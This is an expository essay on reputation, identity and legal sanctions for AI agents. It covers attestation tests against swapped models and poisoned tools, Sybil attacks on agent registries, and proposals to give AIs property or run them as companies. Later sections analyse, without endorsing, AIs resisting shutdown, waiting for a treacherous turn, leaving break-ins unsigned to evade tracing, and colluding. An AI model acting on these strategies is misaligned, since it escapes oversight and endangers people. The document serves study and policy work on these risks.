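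Proving that every step of an agent's reasoning came from the registered configuration would take too much computation for routine use. The design therefore checks the agent at startup, audits its logs periodically, and requires a stronger proof only in a dispute. In a prototype, producing a proof for 16 kilobytes of data took about three minutes, but checking it took less than a tenth of a second.

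Simpler checks can catch many swaps. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the running model, tool and system prompt with approved versions before the agent acts. In its tests, this raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% for swapped models, from 81% to 100% for poisoned tools, and from 27% to 100% for replaced prompts. Some prompt attacks failed even without any defence because the model sometimes refused to follow the new instructions.

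A customer without access to the deployer's computers could send test prompts instead. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a substitute model's answer is close enough to the original's to pass at most about 2% of the time. If the tests are independent, a substitute would pass three in a row at most about eight times in a million. A lightly modified version of the same model might pass much more often, and would be an obvious choice for someone trying to cheat.

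*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* does not check the agent's memory, so an agent with the approved model, tool and prompt could pass while acting on false memories that an attacker planted. Including memory in the hash would create a different problem, because an agent's memory may change with every job.

### How large a change should count?

Hu and colleagues would reset an agent's reputation after any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory, although they acknowledge a "granularity problem" that they don't solve. A hash can't solve it, because it changes completely whether someone corrects a typo or deletes a safety rule. If every change counts, an agent that saves notes to memory will never build up a record. Deployers will also hesitate to fix security flaws, because each repair would reset their ratings. If only a new model counts, a deployer can rewrite the prompt to make a careful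 agent reckless and keep its rating.

A marketplace could judge a change to an agent by its effects. It might run the old and new configurations on the same tasks, and reset the agent's record only if their results differed by more than two runs of the old configuration usually do. The agent would then keep its record after a typo correction but lose it after a switch to a much weaker model. The test would probably miss a change that matters only in rare situations, or a change in an agent that recognises the test.

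Another option is a partial reset. *Tempting the Agent* distinguishes the level of a reputation from its maturity, which is the depth of the track record behind it. After a change, a marketplace could keep the level but reduce the maturity. In the earlier example, it might count the first 1,000 jobs as only 50, with half a complaint. If the new model then drew five complaints in its first 50 jobs, the published rate would be 5.5%, compared with 1.4% under no reset and 10% under a complete reset. The partial reset exposes the decline much sooner than no reset and still gives an honest deployer some credit for past work. The right discount depends on how much the change is likely to alter the agent's behaviour, so a new model should reduce the maturity more than a new greeting.

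Resets also let deployers get rid of bad records. If changing the prompt clears an agent's record, a deployer whose agent has just leaked customers' data will change the prompt. A marketplace could prevent this by attaching good ratings only to the configuration that earned them and also recording serious incidents against the owner. Chan and colleagues' scheme can record incidents by user, so it would allow this. A company whose first three agents had leaked data would then launch its fourth with no good ratings and three incidents on its record, which it could escape only by returning under another name.

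## What happens when an agent can cheaply take a new name?

MJ Rathbun's operator lost nothing by giving up that name, and could have opened another account the same day. Economists noticed this problem when people first began to deal with strangers online. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy in an internet support group. After the group found her out, she joined one for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her. She was last heard from in another group, where she claimed to be dying of AIDS. Friedman and Resnick proved that a community can sustain quite a lot of cooperation even when anyone can return under a new name, but only by treating genuine newcomers badly.

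### Why newcomers have to pay

In their model, players meet at random each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done. Each period, some players leave for good, and the same number of newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone, including strangers, except those who broke the rules in the previous period. That punishment is enough to deter cheating. But if names are free, a player can defect, keep the extra 1, and return in the next period as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

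Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway, so a cheat who takes a new name faces this treatment again. Suppose that 10% of players leave in each period, that the population is large and that mistakes are very rare. A cheat gains 1 now and has a 90% chance of still being in the game next period. In a period when newcomers owe dues, their average payoff is 1.9 lower than that of established players. To offset the gain from cheating, newcomers must therefore owe dues in about 58% of periods, or 1/(0.9 × 1.9). This lowers the average payoff across all players from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes.

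The dues imposed on newcomers can be milder than being cheated. New sellers on eBay had to accept lower prices, and when people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a record had to send a card first. A new AI agent might have to accept lower pay or wait longer for it. Friedman and Resnick found that restricting newcomers to low-stakes dealings is less efficient, because nobody receives what the newcomers lose.

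With an entry fee, newcomers pay their dues up front, so others can trust them at once. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat will shut out poor people who would have behaved well. With AI agents, a fee that a large company would hardly notice could keep out a student with one useful program.

### The value of a name that can be rebuilt

The agent in the earlier example earned 10 more per period with a good name than without one, and its discount factor was 0.95, so losing the name for good would have cost it 190. Suppose that it can instead open a new account and win back its customers after five periods. Its loss is then only

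10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵) ≈ 43

An agent that can gain 100 by cheating will cheat unless starting again under a new name costs it at least another 57. An entry fee or a stake could impose that cost.

The agent could also cheat again each time it recovers. This policy is worth about 415 today, including normal earnings of 10 whenever the agent has a good name, compared with 200 for permanent honesty. A charge of 57 for each offence reduces the 415 to 200, so the charge that deters a single offence also deters repeated offences. If customers discover only half of all offences, the charge has to rise to 157.

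### Why a better reputation can be more tempting

*Tempting the Agent* replaces the fixed waiting time with a model of how a reputation grows. Demand, the amount of money customers entrust to the agent, depends on the reputation's level and its maturity (the depth of the record behind it). In the numerical examples, level and maturity each run from 0 to 1, and demand is the square root of their product. A new agent with a perfect rating but a maturity of 0.04 would attract a fifth of the business an established one could.

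In each period, the agent can work honestly, earn a fee on the money it handles, and spend on quality to improve its future ratings. Or it can deviate once by taking a share of the money, then pay a cost to re-enter the market and start again with a reputation whose level and maturity are close to zero.

A better reputation makes both honest work and theft more profitable. Take an agent that could steal 70% of the money it handles, charges a 6% fee and has a discount factor of 0.9, which are the paper's figures. Suppose also that reputations change so slowly that a cheat would never rebuild one. For every 100 that customers entrust to the agent each period, honest work is worth 60 in total after discounting and theft is worth 70, so theft becomes more attractive as the agent's reputation improves. Only the cost of re-entry keeps less successful agents honest. If that cost equals 5% of the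 business that a perfect reputation would bring, theft pays once the agent has about 45% of that business.

With a discount factor of 0.95, honest work is worth 120 for every 100 entrusted, and a better reputation makes the agent safer. In this slow-moving case, temptation rises with reputation when

share that can be stolen > fee/(1 − discount factor)

The numerical solutions show that when reputations change faster, temptation can rise with reputation over some ranges and fall over others. A marketplace therefore can't assume that its best-rated agents are the safest to trust with large sums.

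In the model, forcing a cheat to start again can also be useful. A cheat that gets a bad rating but keeps its old account still has a mature record, so it recovers sooner. In the numerical solutions, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the cheat had to start again with no record.

### What a stake costs honest agents

Suppose the marketplace requires the 6% agent to deposit a stake equal to 10% of the money it handles. Theft now brings in 60 for every 100 entrusted, instead of 70. If the agent could have earned 3% per period on the deposit elsewhere, the value of honest work also falls, from 60 to 57. Theft still brings in 3 more per 100 than honest work, but the re-entry cost now outweighs that advantage however much business the agent has.

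The deposit costs honest agents money too. *Tempting the Agent* proves that raising the stake never improves the work of an agent that is always honest, and may make it worse, because extra business becomes less profitable. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents theft, and suggests paying a return on deposits. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can increase the busiest agents' temptation to cheat, although under the paper's assumptions it never makes cheating the more profitable choice where honesty was before. These results come from theory and numerical solutions, and nobody has tested them against data from an agent market.

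A stake also needs someone to decide when the agent has forfeited it. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to bonds because a fee doesn't require that decision. But a stake can grow with the amount of money the agent later handles, unlike a fee it has already paid.

### Holding many names at once

An operator can also use many names at once. In a Sybil attack, someone uses many false identities to distort a system that counts identities, for example by giving an agent five-star ratings from a thousand invented customers.

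Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved an impossibility result that limits how well symmetric scoring formulas can resist such attacks. Traupman defines a symmetric system as one where reputations stay the same when somebody relabels the participants, so the formula uses only the pattern of ratings and gives nobody a special role. Suppose a market has 500 members, one of whom has the top score. An attacker could create 500 false accounts that rate each other in the same pattern. The formula can't distinguish the copy from the original, so one of the false accounts must also get the top score.

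But Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric reputation systems are Sybil-proof, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. An asymmetric system might start from the buyer asking for a rating and count only the opinions of people that buyer already has some reason to trust. The 500 false accounts would then have no influence unless someone the buyer trusted had vouched for one of them. Charging for accounts can also make an attack unprofitable, even where the formula would allow it.

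### An open registry with almost no barriers

The ERC-8004 standard shows what can happen when names and ratings are both cheap. It has been live since January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can transfer to someone else. The Reputation Registry stores feedback about the agent, and the Validation Registry is for independent checks of its work.

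*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and feedback record on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May 2026, and found no working Validation Registry on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
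| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can get around this with a second wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they dealt with the agent. They can also enter almost any number, because the standard sets no scale. Some reviewers on Base enter an agent's revenue in the field where others enter a score out of 100.

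The registry's own summary function takes a plain average, so one extreme score can outweigh all the others. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Limiting scores to 100 would prevent that attack, but one more perfect score would still lift the median agent's average above 90, and posting it on Base would cost about a quarter of a cent. The standard's designers warn against unfiltered averages and expect other services to filter out bad reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services exist yet.

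The Sybil figures are less certain than the costs. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same original source of money, but unrelated people can share a source, for instance if they all withdrew from the same exchange. The reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion that one person or group controlled many of the wallets, since the largest groups moved through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

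The study also doesn't show that anyone lost money through a false rating. Little money was at risk, since the median agent on Base had received only about $0.70 in payments, though that is still 259 times the cost of a false review.

### Making false praise expensive

A payment is harder to fake than a review if the money goes to someone else. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a rating system on this idea, using 66 million payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services as it requests them. The payments, made by 162,882 buyers between March and August 2026, totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

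Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a translation service, and another customer has paid $8 to the same service and $8 to a research service. Anduin treats the other customer's spending as evidence in favour of the research service. In the strictest version, the rating can't exceed what the buyer has spent on services it already uses, so the research service scores 4. If a second customer has paid $1 to each service, the score stays at 4. An "amplified" version gives the research service 8, doubling the buyer's limit because two customers now support that service.

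An attacker who owns the research service can invent customers and have them pay it any amount, because the attacker gets the money back. But these customers count as evidence only if they also pay the translation service, which keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's rating can't exceed the amount spent at such honest services, however many customers the attacker invents. Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result doesn't apply to this system because every rating starts from a particular buyer.

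The ratings were tested on 813 buyers who later paid an established provider they had never used before. Together, these buyers had spent $41,331 over the previous 90 days. The table shows how often each method ranked the buyer's actual choice first, and what a simulated attacker would have to spend to reach a high rank with all 813.

| Rating method | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
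|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers who share a provider with this one | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, strictest version | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, amplified version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version predicts choices about as well as the best simple method and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. An attacker would have to divert a fifth of what these buyers had spent in 90 days to recover the $8,259 cost. Selective attacks are cheaper. Taking first place with only the biggest buyer would cost $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent.

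The 813 buyers were only 0.6% of those active in the period, because few came back and tried an established provider that was new to them. The test also measures whether a rating predicts what buyers choose, not whether they were satisfied. More seriously, the proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already uses and that the attacker has never had an honest customer. It therefore covers an unknown agent that fakes a record, but not a popular agent that earns its record and then steals from its customers, as in *Tempting the Agent*.

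*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much such an agent could steal. Each participant extends a fixed amount of trust to certain others, and a payment can go ahead only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The payment ties up that trust until the buyer reports back. A good or neutral report releases it, and a bad one uses it up permanently. If honest participants extend trust of 10 to each of two dishonest ones, at most 20 of the honest participants' money can be at risk at any time. The limit held in tests with 10,000 false identities. But authorising an ordinary payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is 4 to 21 times the median payment in Anduin's data, so the method suits larger purchases.

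Anduin and AgentValve both impose Friedman and Resnick's dues on newcomers. In Anduin, a new provider has no rating until a customer with the right connections risks using it. In AgentValve, a new provider pays a fee to one of a set of participants that the system assumes are honest, which gives those participants some control over who can enter the market.

### Tying every agent to a person or company

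"Know Your Agent" schemes, named after banks' "know your customer" checks, provide thin identity by tying each agent to a verified person or company. A marketplace can then exclude an operator instead of an account. In the earlier example, this would restore the loss from cheating to 190, as long as the operator couldn't return through a friend or a new company.

Ramji and colleagues point out that verification doesn't show whether an agent is any good, so customers would still need ratings. Verification also reduces privacy. If an agent consults a doctor, a lawyer and a debt adviser for its user under one identifier, others could connect those visits. Friedman and Resnick raised this concern in 2001, arguing that online support groups for people with AIDS couldn't function without some guarantee of anonymity. Checks could also exclude people who lack the right documents, and they take time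 and money that may be hard to justify for an agent selling one-cent answers.

Ford and Strauss argue that disposable identities, rather than anonymity, are usually what undermines accountability online. They propose in-person gatherings at which each person can get one pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick had earlier suggested a cryptographic way to limit each person to one pseudonym, the "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which they explain with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant seals a new pseudonym in the envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the pseudonym, so the applicant can prove that the pseudonym is genuine, but the intermediary doesn't know what it is.

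Each person would get one such identifier for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a set of support groups. A larger arena makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also lets others link more of a person's activity. The rule would need adjusting for AI agents, because a company may have good reasons to run thousands of them. One solution would be to let the company open as many accounts as it likes under one pseudonym, with a serious offence by any account counting against all of them.

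A pseudonym of this kind makes a bad name permanent, but doesn't help a victim recover money. If the name is worth 190, an agent that can steal 500 still has a reason to, and nobody can find out who owns the agent. An intermediary like the one Chan and colleagues describe could identify the owner so that the victim could sue, but users would have to trust it. A stake of at least 310 would remove the incentive without revealing the owner, if the marketplace were certain to detect the theft.

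Each of these schemes needs someone to issue the identifiers and others to recognise them. A single marketplace can do both for its own agents, but agents on the open internet have no central governing authority, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The report also lists identity standards for agents among the missing pieces of infrastructure. Until marketplaces recognise each other's identifiers, an operator banned from one can still start afresh at another.

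## Does an agent need property of its own before a sanction can work?

Operators usually pay the stakes and fees that protect agent markets. This may be enough to deter misbehavior if the operator cares about the money and controls the agent. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that it won't be enough for capable AIs with goals of their own, because those AIs need something of their own to lose. The paper proposes letting them own property, make contracts and sue. Its argument is that the law can't deter an AI that already expects the worst, and this doesn't depend on AIs being conscious or able to suffer.

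### Why the threat adds nothing

Under current law an AI system is property, and its owner may alter or delete it at will. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has every reason to switch the first one off, and a system that can plan ahead will foresee this. A court's threat to shut the system down for breaking the law then gives it no additional reason to obey. Salib and Goldstein cite a similar point by the economist George Stigler, that if robbery already carries the death penalty, a robber risks no further punishment by killing the witnesses.

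Becker's condition can express the same idea. Let V be what an AI would gain by carrying on with its goal, and s the chance that humans will shut it down however well it behaves. If the sanction is also a shutdown, the AI can lose only (1 − s) × V, so the threat deters it when

p × (1 − s) × V ≥ g

where p is the chance of a sanction and g is the gain from misbehaving. With V at 1,000 and p at one in four, an AI with a 10% chance of being shut down anyway won't misbehave for less than 225. At 90%, a gain of 25 is enough to tempt it. The threat loses all its force only when s reaches 100%, but it weakens long before that.

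The argument applies only to an AI whose own goal would be set back if humans replaced it. An agent that aims only to get its user's code working loses nothing when a better agent takes over.

### The game between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes deleting or retraining the AI.

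| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Only the order of these payoffs matters, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein intend the game for AIs of moderate power, which could plausibly win a conflict but might also lose. They consider current systems weaker than that because humans can still switch them off.

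A right not to be deleted would be a simple but fragile remedy. Humans could keep an AI working for them but spare it the worst treatment, so that its payoff is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting, which gives it 1,000, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which gives them 3,000. But if an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans must give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI from fighting. That leaves them with less than 3,000, so no division satisfies both sides. Every improvement in the AI's treatment also leaves humans worse off, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep their promise.

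### How repeated trade changes the game

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time for its own project. Without enforceable contracts, each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. For example, each party could get 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does, while a party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. If a court makes the cheater pay damages that reduce its payoff to 2, both parties do better by keeping the bargain.

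Each trade earns a side only 3, while a successful attack earns it 5,000, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking a peaceful partner. War remains possible because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, before AIs become dangerous, as a costly signal that humans intend to trade.

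Their calculation ignores discounting, which they think would only increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the players are very patient. If each side values the next trade at d times the present one, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. At 0.999, all future trade is worth 3,000, so attacking is worth more, however long trading could have continued. Even without discounting, attacking would be worth more if the relationship had more than about a 1 in 1,667 chance of ending after each trade. The players would need less patience if each trade brought larger gains or if less time passed between trades.

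The trading also can't have a known last round, because knowing which round was last stopped most of the models in ALIGN from cooperating. Humans must also still have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AIs become better at every task. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves $200 by paying an accountant $300 to do it in an hour. An AI that is short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers, but one that is short of energy might not, because humans need energy too and the AI would do better to take it from them.

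If trade continues, ordinary sanctions become possible. A court could fine an AI that has savings, or bar it from a line of business as it might disbar a lawyer. It could also match the penalty to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence. They would base the penalty on how much the violation helped the AI escape control, since such violations may not have hurt anyone yet.

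### Whether reputation could replace the rights

A reputation system may give an AI something to lose without any change in the law, at least in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued in *Order Without Law* (1991) that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes mostly through informal norms and reputation. Salib and Goldstein accept this for small groups, but argue that trade between strangers needs formal rules, and they expect the AI economy to consist largely of such trade. The evidence from agents fits this view so far. Reputation worked well among the nine agents in ALIGN's donation game, but very badly in the open ERC-8004 registries, where most reviewers looked like Sybils.

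An AI with a good reputation may attract more customers, but its owner can take everything it earns and break any promise to share the proceeds. Losing that reputation then does the AI very little harm, unless its own goal is to serve those customers. An AI with other goals may therefore need some property of its own before concern for its reputation can restrain it. Reputation could also develop through enforceable trade, as each side learns that the other keeps its bargains.

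### A company run by AIs

Salib and Goldstein don't settle which AI would hold the rights when one model can run as thousands of copies. The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, that Arbel and colleagues propose would address this problem. The company would own the property, humans would own the company, and AIs would run it.

In the home-network story, the homeowner would register a company, put some money into it, and appear in the register as its owner, which supplies the thin identity. She would then give a Claude agent the company's master key, a secret code that produces digital signatures. Any act signed with the key would legally be the company's act. Claude could issue narrower keys, called tokens, to its seventeen copies and to other models. One copy might be allowed to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A shop or bank would check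 each signature against the public register before going ahead, as a browser checks a website's certificate.

If something went wrong, investigators could follow the signatures from the token to the company and then to the homeowner. Victims could sue the company, and a court could seize its money or computing resources. The company couldn't defend itself by saying that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions, because the law wouldn't recognise any actor below the company. The homeowner would normally lose only what she had invested in the company.

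Arbel and colleagues expect some people to adopt the scheme voluntarily, since limited liability is attractive and customers like having someone they can sue. But they think the law will eventually have to require it, because some people harmed by an AI never chose to deal with it, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, and others, such as money launderers, prefer not to know who the other party is.

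### Would such a company have stable goals?

Arbel and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that A-corps would sort AIs into groups that share a goal, which is what thick identity requires. They note that any goal takes resources, and that an AI can't run without computing power. If the AI manager gives broad powers to an AI with different aims, that AI can spend the company's money on its own projects, and the manager has no legal remedy. A careful manager will therefore share control only with AIs it trusts.

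Suppose the manager is a copy of Claude whose user wants a flight to Istanbul, and another copy has been prompted to get one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the second copy only compare taxi fares to the airport, then give it more power as trust grows. Some managers will misjudge their colleagues, and those companies will waste their money and fail. Arbel and colleagues argue that the surviving companies would act like single agents with stable goals, and that nobody would need to count the AIs inside them.

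Nobody has yet tried this. Arbel and colleagues answer doubters by citing an online simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal incentives, but the simulation can't show whether groups of AIs would sort themselves by goal over months of trading. The simulated Cournot market suggests that a model doesn't always guard a company's money carefully, since one firm kept colluding as its fines mounted.

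Market selection also doesn't reliably produce lawful conduct, because it removes companies that lose money, and some crimes are profitable. Suppose an offence brings in 100, and a court imposes a fine of 400 one time in ten. The fines cost 40 per offence on average, so even a company with stable goals can gain an average of 60 by offending, and it will outgrow its honest rivals. Selection favours obedience only if enforcement already meets Becker's condition, that the expected penalty exceeds the gain from the offence.

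The certificates also have a gap, because a bank can refuse an unsigned payment but an AI can log in to a router with a default password without signing anything. Under the proposal, an act without a certificate isn't the company's act, so an AI manager could sign its purchases and leave its break-ins unsigned. Arbel and colleagues would penalise AIs that operate outside the system, and they expect such AIs to have trouble buying computing power. Investigators might then trace a break-in through whoever paid for the computers behind it, but that would be slower and less certain than reading a signature, especially if the AI ran on someone's own machine.

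The company's human owners could also undermine this arrangement. Arbel and colleagues concede that if the AI has a private goal, an owner might pay out all the assets as dividends and close the company. The AI would again have nothing to lose, and victims would have nothing to collect. They reply that the owner of a profitable company might prefer to pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the assets on its own goals. The sanction would then depend on the owner's generosity.

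### Roman funds and arrested ships

Roman law partly addressed the problem of owners who empty the fund. A master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*, which the slave managed but the master legally owned. A creditor could sue the master for up to the fund's value, including any money the master had fraudulently withdrawn. Traders could therefore deal with the slave, and the master's other property was usually safe. The slave often had his own reason to protect the fund, since he might one day use it to buy his freedom.

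A similar rule for AI agents would let a deployer set aside a fund for each agent and limit claims to that amount. The law could require a registered minimum so the deployer couldn't leave the fund nearly empty. It could also require insurance, which would pay victims even when the harm exceeded the fund. But insurance would also protect the agent from the loss, unless misconduct raised its premiums and the premiums came out of money it needed.

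*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* uses maritime law as a model. Claimants can sue a ship itself, because ships can do great damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owner doesn't appear and pay, sell it or its cargo to satisfy the claim. The paper's example is an AI that earns enough to cover its own server costs and is still running years after its owner has died. If it caused harm, a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI could be subject to sanctions without being given a vote or judged to be conscious.

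Arresting a ship works even though the ship has no interests of its own, because a court can sell it to compensate the claimant and because the owner usually wants it back. Only the first reason applies to an AI without an owner. Seizing the AI's funds would still compensate the victim and might stop the AI from running, but it would deter the AI only if the AI had foreseen the seizure and given it weight when deciding how to act. Software is also harder to detain than a ship, because another copy may be running in another country.

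The arrangements differ in who owns the money and in what the AI itself stands to lose.

| Arrangement | Who owns the money | What the AI can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Stake from a deployer | The deployer | Nothing, unless its task depends on the stake |
| Fund like the *peculium* | The deployer | The budget it works with |
| Arrest, as with a ship | The owner, if there is one | Its funds and its ability to run |
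| Algorithmic corporation | The company | The company's resources, including any share it may spend on its own goals |
| Property rights for AIs | The AI | Its savings and its future trade |

### Agents with interests to protect

Kolt warns that self-interested agents may compete with their principals and resist being switched off, a concern that applies to most of these schemes. The salary that Arbel and colleagues suggest would formally permit part of this conflict, since the AI would spend company money on aims its owner doesn't share.

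Salib and Goldstein can reply that the AIs they have in mind already have such aims and therefore a reason to resist shutdown, because a switched-off AI can't achieve anything. Property would give these AIs a peaceful way to pursue their goals. Arbel and colleagues add that if an A-corp outlasts any one of its copies, its AIs may come to care more about the company's survival than their own, though they admit that some copies might still resist shutdown.

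These replies are persuasive for an AI already at odds with its owner, but Kolt is also concerned about agents that aren't. A coding agent that does what its user asks doesn't need savings. Giving it some and training it to guard them could create a conflict. Salib and Goldstein prefer to grant rights early, to AIs that humans can still control, which makes this conflict more likely.

### An AI that waits

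A capable AI might obey the law while it is weak, accumulate money, and turn on humans once no court could enforce a judgment against it. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues answer that an AI planning one would try to gather resources anyway, and that A-corps would keep those resources where courts could see and confiscate them. Other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would also have a reason to help stop the AI. But some might expect to profit more by joining it, so it is hard to predict whether they would help.

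Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make an eventual conflict worse if a moderately powerful AI used its wealth to become so strong that it no longer feared humans or needed to trade with them. They would rely on the ban on unsupervised self-improvement, and on defences that mean an AI would lose a lot by attacking, such as a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency.

In one illustration of the cost of conflict, a war destroys 20% of all resources and either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from a war and will no longer be satisfied with half. Peace also brings gains from future trade, which these figures leave out, but those gains would have to grow along with the AI's power to keep peace more attractive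 than war.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that granting rights can't make conflict more likely, because in their model an AI of moderate power that lacks rights will almost certainly attack. If that assumption is wrong, either because developers can retrain a misaligned AI without a fight or because its goals are close enough to theirs that neither side wants one, granting it property could create a danger instead of postponing one. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some of their results would change if the conflict didn't start out as a prisoner's dilemma.

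They are less worried that humans would be unable to reverse a mistake, because they expect people to unite and withdraw the rights if some AIs did something terrifying. That may be true, but it weakens the incentive they want to create. An AI has less to gain from obeying the law if it could lose its property because of what a different AI did.

### Who ends up with the money

If A-corps succeed, they will accumulate wealth, and AIs will control more of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation may otherwise go to the few companies that develop the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds. These taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, because an AI may not respond by working less. Voters could also keep AIs out of critical sectors or limit an A-corp's size until it had a good record. All of this assumes that the wealth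 doesn't buy influence over the people who set the taxes and limits.

A more immediate concern is that people will use the limited liability of A-corps to avoid paying for harm. An owner could put 400 into a company and let it take risks that might cost strangers 10,000. The company would be judgment-proof, meaning it would have too few assets to pay what it owed. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would mostly be useful for crime.

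Arbel and colleagues reply that their companies would have publicly identified owners, and that courts can already reach an owner's personal assets when a company has too little capital or is a cover for fraud. They want courts to use that power aggressively, and would accept unlimited liability if it proved necessary. But limited liability is one of the main incentives they offer people to register, so the more of it courts take away, the more the scheme will depend on compulsion.

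### A budget instead of ownership

For many agents, fines taken from the deployer's money might work as well as fines taken from property of their own. If fines helped reduce collusion in the Cournot market, they worked on models that owned nothing and had only a firm's profit to maximise. A marketplace could similarly require a deployer to deposit 1,000 in an account that its trading agent needs for its work, and deduct a fine whenever the agent breaks a rule. The deployer would own the money and could close the account, but the agent would still have a reason to avoid fines as long as it was trying to trade.

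This works because the agent wants to do the work that the deployer's money pays for. An AI that would rather use its computing time for something else has little reason to protect a budget it may spend only on its owner's business. It might even welcome a fine that ended the work. Salib and Goldstein have the better argument for that kind of AI, because the sanction has to take away something the AI can use for its own purposes, and the AI has to believe that behaving well would have let it keep that thing.

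Researchers could test how much ownership matters by running the same model in the same market under the same fines, and letting it keep its unspent money for a project of its choice in only half of the runs. If it broke the rules equally often in both halves, that would be evidence that a budget is enough for fines to work on that model.

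## Can an AI agent deserve punishment?

A marketplace can fine a trading agent without asking whether the agent deserves it, but a criminal conviction declares that the defendant did wrong and was to blame. In 1494 a French judge sentenced a young pig to hang for killing a baby in its cradle. *Governing “Things”* (Wilson, 2024) discusses the case alongside modern proposals to punish AI. Few people today would say that the pig deserved to hang, even though it killed the child.

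### Causing harm, answering for it and being to blame

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian has caused the injury, is to blame for it, and is liable to pay damages and go to prison. When a human causes harm, all three kinds are usually present, but with AI agents one can be present without the others.

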